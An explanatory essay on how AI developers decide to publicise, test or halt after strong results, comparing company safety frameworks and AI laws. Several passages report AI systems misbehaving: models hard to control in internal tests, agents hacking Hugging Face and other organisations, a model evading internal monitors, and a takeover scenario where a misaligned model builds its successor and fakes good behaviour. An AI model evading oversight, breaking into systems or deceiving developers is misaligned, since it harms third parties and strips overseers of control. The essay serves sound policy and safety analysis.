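# How AGI projects decide to publicise, safety-check or halt after a strong result

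## What an AI project must decide when it gets a strong result

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Occasionally one of them gets a strong result, which is an outcome that shows a capability clearly beyond what people knew AI to have. The result may be a trained model, a training method, or something a model produced, such as a proof. The company must then decide whether to publicise the result, which means telling people outside the project that it exists, whether or not the company also gives them the means to reproduce or use it. It must also decide which dangers to check for and when, and whether to continue or halt. Halting means stopping a training run, a line of research or the whole project. A pause is a halt that the company intends to end.

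In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating these decisions. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills also reported that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models (models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached) for internal use instead of offering them to the public. Some insiders said the companies should train no new models at all, while others thought the control problem could be fixed. Because the sources are anonymous, the report is decent evidence that the debate is happening but weak evidence about how many people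 hold each view.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded by citing new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which challenges the view that internal use is the cautious middle course. Holding a model back from the public widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. The company's own systems also stay exposed to the stronger model.

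Outside the companies, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. In the essay Lifland responds to, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a stop both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and Amodei thinks safe development is possible. Amodei instead wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concedes that commercial incentives work against pacing.

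### From a planned run to public release

What a company can still undo depends on how far along a model is. At the start there is only a planned training run, with a design, data and a claim on many chips. Cancelling it destroys nothing, though it loses time. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei called that a substantial delay because, he said, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

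In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, across a very large body of data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Staff can track pretraining by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms, gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

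Staff cannot tell from a model's log-perplexity which abilities it has gained. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 but admits to not knowing what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The company can stop pretraining at any moment and delete the weights, the numbers that make up the model, but it cannot recover the computing it has already used. If it keeps the weights, someone may steal them.

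In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that pass. Many tasks involve running code or using tools, so the model now acts on other systems. Staff can restore an earlier snapshot (a copy of the model saved partway through training), but this doesn't undo a break-in. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by halting all frontier-model workloads in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each one before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

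Testing overlaps with training. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff evaluated several snapshots, including a version with no safeguards, and outside groups ran some tests of their own. What a bad result obliges a company to do depends on its safety framework, the written policy in which it links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The framework contains capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company must add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it in either of two ways:

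- It finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack from start to finish on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

Staff may also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People outside the company mostly see system cards, which report one model's tests, risks and release decision, and risk reports, which are periodic accounts of the overall risk across all the company's models and safeguards. After testing, the company can still send the model back for more training or shelve it.

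Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, including for research on the next model. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour and six weeks before publishing the system card. Switching a model off is still easy at this stage, because every copy runs on machines the company controls. It is much harder to remove what the model has already contributed, such as code in the company's systems or experiments that shaped the next training run.

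A restricted release gives access only to selected partners. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can cut partners off, but they keep whatever they have learned or built. A public release makes the model available to anyone who signs up, or publishes its weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can halt a public release by withdrawing the model, though this will anger customers. Once it has published the weights, anyone can hold a copy, and the developer has no realistic way to recall them. Some companies therefore choose staged release, widening access in steps, for example with smaller versions first, so that they can stop between steps.

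### What a company can make public

A company that publicises a strong result may reveal that the result exists, what the model produced, how the company built the model, or the model itself. Most arguments about openness fail to distinguish these disclosures, but they should, because rivals, misusers and regulators each gain something different from them.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Rivals learned that the capability was within reach and that OpenAI was close to it. Someone planning a cyberattack learned nothing usable, except perhaps that OpenAI's weights were worth stealing. Regulators probably gained most, because they learned which model was involved and what the danger was, and had time to ask questions before release. Progress figures also show how far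 a company has got without showing how it got there. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss measurements while admitting that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Publishing a model's output is more persuasive than announcing what the model can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Anyone with the training can check the proof, so it gave rivals solid evidence of the model's ability without showing them how to build it. This proof is of no use to someone who wants to cause harm, but publishing a working attack on unpatched software would let others carry it out. A regulator can use an output like this to judge a model's ability, but not how the model behaves when left to work alone.

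Publishing the method saves a rival the most work. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI observed in a 2026 cybersecurity action plan that advanced capabilities diffuse quickly as techniques spread and competitors adapt. Someone who wants to misuse a frontier training method usually lacks the chips to do so, at least at first, while a regulator can use it to learn what to look for in other companies' work.

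Safety techniques are also methods, but the purpose of publishing them is to let rivals benefit. OpenAI described a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. A competitor that copies the system becomes safer but needs extra computing, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, a "race to the top" on safety, relies on other companies adopting such techniques once someone publishes them.

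A project can also release the model itself. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched Astra as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Once a model is released, rivals can measure it and study its answers. Misusers get whatever capability the safeguards don't block, and if the weights are published, they could try to remove the safeguards too. Regulators can test the model directly instead of relying on the developer's account, but only after the public has begun to use it.

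### How the decisions affect one another

A company can run a safety check before training, before internal deployment or before public release, and the timing limits what it can find. Before training, it can examine only its preparations, because there is no model yet. Anthropic's six-week delay came at this stage and was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the next model (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Before internal deployment, the company can test a model, but usually an early one. By the time of public release, staff may have used the model for weeks, which gives the company better evidence, but it has already taken the risks of internal use. If training continues during the check, the snapshot that staff tested is no longer the newest model.

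If publicity makes rivals hurry, a company may feel it has less time for checking and cut its tests short. Publicity also informs people with the power to stop the project, including lawmakers, who can't react to a result they haven't heard of. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Three days later, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on a US congressional website, described lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. It is hard to attribute those efforts to any one announcement, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed security incidents. The bill was also still in preparation, so it could not yet stop any project.

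Success can make it harder for a company to halt, because stopping means giving up revenue. After Astra's launch, demand strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company suspended new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, according to Siddiqui. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that shifting focus towards safety would have a downside but said it was worth it. He had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, which makes sense if the main fear is stopping alone.

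In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Some staff will want to keep working on a strong result, while those who distrust it can protest, resign or talk to reporters. Amodei adds that being ahead speeds up the whole field but also gives a careful company more influence over the others, so even people who worry about the pace may see a strong result as a reason to keep going.

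A less obvious obstacle to halting is that the company relies on the model for part of its research. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday. Amodei had already written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. The effect of a halt therefore depends on what the company stops. It can stop training the next model and still use the current one. If it stops internal use, it immediately loses much of its research labour. It may also lose some of its protection, since OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models.

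Clear evidence of danger helps staff who want to stop, because they no longer have to argue from speculation. If the project has set a capability threshold, they can also point to that prior commitment. The project must still choose how clear the evidence has to be. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability, which is a far lower bar than showing that the model had it.

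Pachocki proposes that developers agree in advance on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Davidmanheim objects that perplexity per token isn't comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token, so comparing the figures directly would make them seem closer to a shared limit than they are.

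## Who decides, and what company policies and laws require

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run the tests, a committee makes a recommendation, and the chief executive (or someone they designate) accepts or rejects it. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's process starts when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and AI agents that only its own staff will use if they are a substantial advance. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it also picks a snapshot to test during training.

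OpenAI staff first run automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.

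The chief executive can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. That leaves the board as the only real check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and a release, so the board must already be following the decision to stop a release in time.

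It is less clear who runs the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risk separately, so the disagreement is partly about a name. Dividing the work this way could still matter, because some risks span more than one subject. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to hack and act alone for long periods could evade the company's monitoring, and so weaken its ability to track every other risk.

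### From a "Critical" test result to a required action

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. At "Critical", it also needs adequate safeguards during development. For all three kinds of Critical capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement), the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt.

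Astra was the first test of this rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so they built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the host machine when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

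OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. For the 25 days before that, OpenAI had said publicly that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it had paused some work on Astra while continuing the rest under stricter controls.

Whether this followed the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. The framework requires a halt for models that have reached Critical. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach it, the requirement is "extreme caution" and additional safeguards, which is roughly what OpenAI supplied. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that practice, the duty would have begun on 7 August, unless OpenAI had already specified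 the Critical standard. The framework's published examples of safeguards cover only the High level, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but the update was late. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers containment during research, alignment testing and monitoring for internal deployment, and protections against misuse after release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December, so the April 2025 text still seems to be current.

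The framework also sets no numerical standard for safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that, without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For example, when OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the framework offers no way to tell whether 91.5% is enough. Refusals are only one of several layers of safeguards. Another is monitoring of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

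OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and conceded that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

Some of the changes OpenAI made during these weeks move decisions to an earlier stage and to more junior people. Astra and similar models must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This default is stricter than the one for releases, where the chief executive can accept a remaining risk, but it applies to a single activity rather than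 a project.

### Anthropic's reports and Google DeepMind's safety cases

Anthropic organises its decisions around its risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company introduced the present structure in version 3.0, in February, when it also dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

According to its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) publishes a risk report every three to six months, with its decision on whether to continue developing and deploying AI in light of the risks. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. It did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

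The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields such as AI itself. In April, the threshold for automated AI research was progress fast enough to fit two years' worth into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack capability, so it did not require Anthropic to restrict the model's release. The company did so anyway, largely because of the model's hacking skills. It assesses cyber risk under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California law and other rules. A result that would oblige OpenAI to halt development therefore has no counterpart in Anthropic's scaling policy.

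Version 2 of the policy gave the final decision on thresholds to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the policy. Under version 3 the company's leaders still decide, but more people see the reasoning. The risk reports go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and independent outsiders can review them. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and will eventually elect a majority, which gives it influence over who runs the company but no quick way to stop a particular training run.

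Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and the review that a model goes through before internal deployment. According to the report, misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use than through outside customers' use. If that is right, a policy that checks models only at public release checks them too late, at least for this risk.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, and the August report lists changed thresholds for AI research and for new biological weapons. Companies should be able to fix bad rules, and rigid commitments can keep safety staff on work that turns out not to help. But a company that can change its rules can also move a threshold just as a model approaches it. Anthropic publishes the old versions with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least compare them.

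The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory treatment of misalignment. Staff run tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, they write a safety case, and a governance council made up of company staff must find it adequate before general release. For the AI research levels, Google DeepMind also reviews large-scale internal deployments.

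| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3 (September 2025) |
| What triggers a check | A deployment that might reach a threshold | The reporting schedule, or release of a significantly more capable model | A test result that raises an alert |
| Training and internal use | Internal agents that are a major advance; training, if the model may be Critical | Risk reports deal with unreleased models; separate review before internal use | Large internal deployments, for AI research levels |
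| Who decides | Chief executive; the board can reverse | Company leaders; board and trust receive the reports | Internal councils |
| What outsiders see | Test results and reasons for major deployments, with redactions | Risk reports and system cards, with redactions | Governments may hear of a serious unmitigated risk |
| If rivals go ahead | May lower safeguards, under conditions | Commitments depend partly on rivals | May depend on whether rivals adopt similar measures |

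All three companies leave themselves room to proceed if a rival does. OpenAI's version is the most detailed. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause covers safeguards and doesn't expressly allow OpenAI to resume development it has halted, although weaker safeguards would be easier to specify and could end a halt sooner.

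Anthropic puts its commitments about competitors in a separate appendix. In version 3.0, it promised to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because the delay depends on Anthropic being ahead, that promise is weakest when several companies are close together, which is how Amodei describes the US frontier. Google DeepMind recommends its measures to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do.

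### What the law adds

Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. US state AI laws mostly require disclosure, and let the company decide whether to hold a model back.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more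 than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of casualties.

SB 53 does not require a developer to file anything before deploying a model internally. The developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A model could therefore be in heavy use inside a company for weeks before the state receives anything about it.

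Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody would have to qualify under another provision. One such provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little deterrent to a company with billions in revenue. The duty to follow the published framework may have more force, because it lets a court enforce a company's own promises.

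Whether the law can enforce OpenAI's commitment to halt depends on which of its promises count. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Its top tier for cyber risk repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI instead says that development and internal use of a model may continue where the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but a prosecutor who wanted to enforce the halt would have a harder case than if only the Preparedness Framework existed. Anthropic similarly separates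 its voluntary policy from its compliance framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part of the bill most likely to stop a release, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

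The US federal government has relied on voluntary testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Governments were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In 2026 the US government also placed holds on Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though both models later reached the public. Since a voluntary review doesn't by itself give the government power to impose a hold, either the company has to agree to wait or the government has to use some other legal power.

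The European Union's AI Act puts more duties on developers before release. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate and secure the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

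The Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply. A company that signs it gives the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it puts the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The first report on a serious incident is due within 2 days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so its reports could lag behind what it knows when it releases several models in quick succession.

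Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's requirements apply to a model that a company is still testing internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. On a broad reading, this exemption covers training runs and experiments that go wrong inside a laboratory. On a narrower reading, a developer that intends to sell a model must manage its risks throughout development. The European Commission's guidelines support the narrower reading, since they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pretraining run.

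The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not seem to cover a model that escaped a test and attacked an outside company, as in the Hugging Face case, because nobody intended that attack.

A model that the company never sells is harder still to bring under the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, suggests that a model used only for internal processes is not on the market, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that research on its next model fits this description, but the Commission could answer that the research is essential to the products the company sells. If the company won, keeping the strongest models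 for internal use, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, would also take them outside most of the EU's rules.

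## The case for making strong results public early

If a company can avoid most of the EU's rules by never selling its strongest model, outsiders may know least about the most advanced models. People who want companies to publicise strong results early see this as a danger in itself, but they disagree about what a company should publish. Some want it to release the model, some want the weights, and some would settle for test results and an account of the risks.

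### Iterative deployment

OpenAI follows a policy of iterative deployment, releasing gradually stronger models and using what it learns from each to prepare for the next. In 2019, the company initially withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry behind that decision misplaced but says the episode led OpenAI to iterative deployment.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because it gives people and institutions time to see what AI does, adjust the economy and write regulations, which is easier while the stakes are low. OpenAI also said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it expected to learn more from running weaker systems in the real world than from abstract planning.

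The argument about adjustment is strongest if harm grows faster than the size of a jump in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the jump's size. Ten equal steps would then do a tenth as much harm as one jump covering the same distance. If harm were only proportional to size, smaller steps would not reduce the total harm by themselves, and the argument would depend on what people learn between steps.

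That learning depends on each model resembling the next. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, so it made sense to practise by treating weak models with great caution. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Someone who expects a sudden jump, perhaps because AI takes over AI research, has much less reason to accept that claim. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive".

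The current wording, from April 2026, puts more weight on society's defences. Altman writes that society has to contend with each new level of capability, and that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He adds that this isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company may sometimes need to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. It may also have to trade some of its users' freedom for resilience, he writes. He was still defending the strategy on 18 November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several companies and government systems. According to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Altman described these incidents as learning experiences and said contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

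There is decent evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a long-running model met unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited use. The company presents this as support for iterative deployment, but the faults appeared during limited internal use, so the case does little to show that public release is necessary. A defender of early release could reply that millions of customers will try things that a few hundred employees won't.

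OpenAI doesn't treat the doctrine as a duty to release everything. It said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment outweighed the benefits, and in September 2026 it halted the rollout of an advanced model over safety concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI also has an obvious commercial motive for releasing models, a complaint that The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes about the company's principles as a whole. The doctrine may still be right, but OpenAI's confidence in it shouldn't count for much by itself.

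### Lifland's argument against delaying public release alone

Iterative deployment is mostly about what happens once a model reaches users. In Lifland's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), the concern is what the company does with the model before then. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about how AI might escape human control, and the argument starts from a simplified version of such a takeover:

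1. A company deploys a model internally, and the model carries out AI research on its own.
2. The model helps to develop a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so. Otherwise the company deploys it internally and the process repeats.

Lifland thinks safety checks at public release come too late, even though that is when the catastrophe happens. By then, the model that did the research has shaped its successor's goals, so if the earlier model was misaligned or loyal to a few people, the one awaiting release probably is too. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5 by December of that year, so a check in 2030, when the first people die, would be useless.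 The story illustrates the argument but is not evidence that events would go this way.

Lifland doubts that the company could keep the dangerous successor contained. The model might appear safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it. The company would be under pressure to release it, because it would be extremely useful and rivals would be pressing ahead. It might also escape, or someone might steal its weights.

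Holding back only the public version widens the gap between the AI a company has internally and what the public can use. Society has less chance to understand the technology and react, and people inside the company gain power over everyone else. Outsiders also lose tools that could help them coordinate or do safety research. Lifland thinks a restricted release to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public one, and tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. This is compatible with Lifland's later call to pause AI research, since a pause would stop the internal work too.

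Lifland suspects that some safety laws make matters worse, since they may encourage companies to delay releasing a model while still using it internally. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose duties on companies that release a model, and legal liability for harm would also fall mainly on public products, because internal use rarely harms anyone directly. This worry seems stronger for government holds, such as those on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, than for SB 53, whose duties are mostly paperwork and partly cover internal use.

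In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that a company must have a new model on public release for at least 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. Amodei had proposed a waiting period before such use, initially 60 to 90 days. Under Patel's rule, companies could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its alignment and monitoring enough to let the public use a model, it shouldn't trust that model to build its successor.

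This argument is persuasive about misaligned models but weaker about misuse. If a determined stranger could trick a model that faithfully follows instructions into helping with a bioweapon, the model might be fairly safe among vetted staff but dangerous in public. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch the model helping with a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch rogue agents sabotaging the next model either. That is a good reply if the same monitors do both jobs. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubted that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to build its successor. The doubt seems right, because a model that can fake good behaviour in tests could presumably also fake it with customers for 90 days.

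Patel expects the gap to grow unless someone intervenes. As AI research speeds up, the same delay means a larger difference in capability. A public release also requires work on safeguards, legal questions and cloud partnerships, which a company racing to build its next model would rather skip. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites a leaked investors' letter for the claim that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026.

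### Outsiders cannot stop what they don't know about

A project can have a strong result long before the public learns what it means. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls the night in mid-2023 when OpenAI's researchers first felt confident that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He and a colleague stayed at the office, wondering how to alert people to the significance of what they had seen. OpenAI didn't release a reasoning model until September 2024. For more than a year, legislators who might have wanted to slow this work could have heard, at most, rumours about it.

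Early publicity matters because most of the people who could halt a project work outside the company. A regulator, for example, can't ask for the test results of a model it hasn't heard of. Employees can warn outsiders, but they take risks in doing so and may know only some of the facts. Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported on a letter in which current and former staff said that the companies were already concealing risks.

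The AI Futures Project argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy raises both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of a few people gaining too much power. The Manhattan Project hid its work from nearly all of Congress but not from Soviet spies. An AI company that keeps a result secret could likewise leave its own country's legislators uninformed while a foreign intelligence service learns about it.

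Publicising a result does not give people the power to act on it, and they may not understand what they have heard. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". If that gap exists for models anyone can use, putting a model on sale won't necessarily show the public how capable it is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil with a related worry: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, publicity has to come before a lasting halt, because without it too few people would support one.

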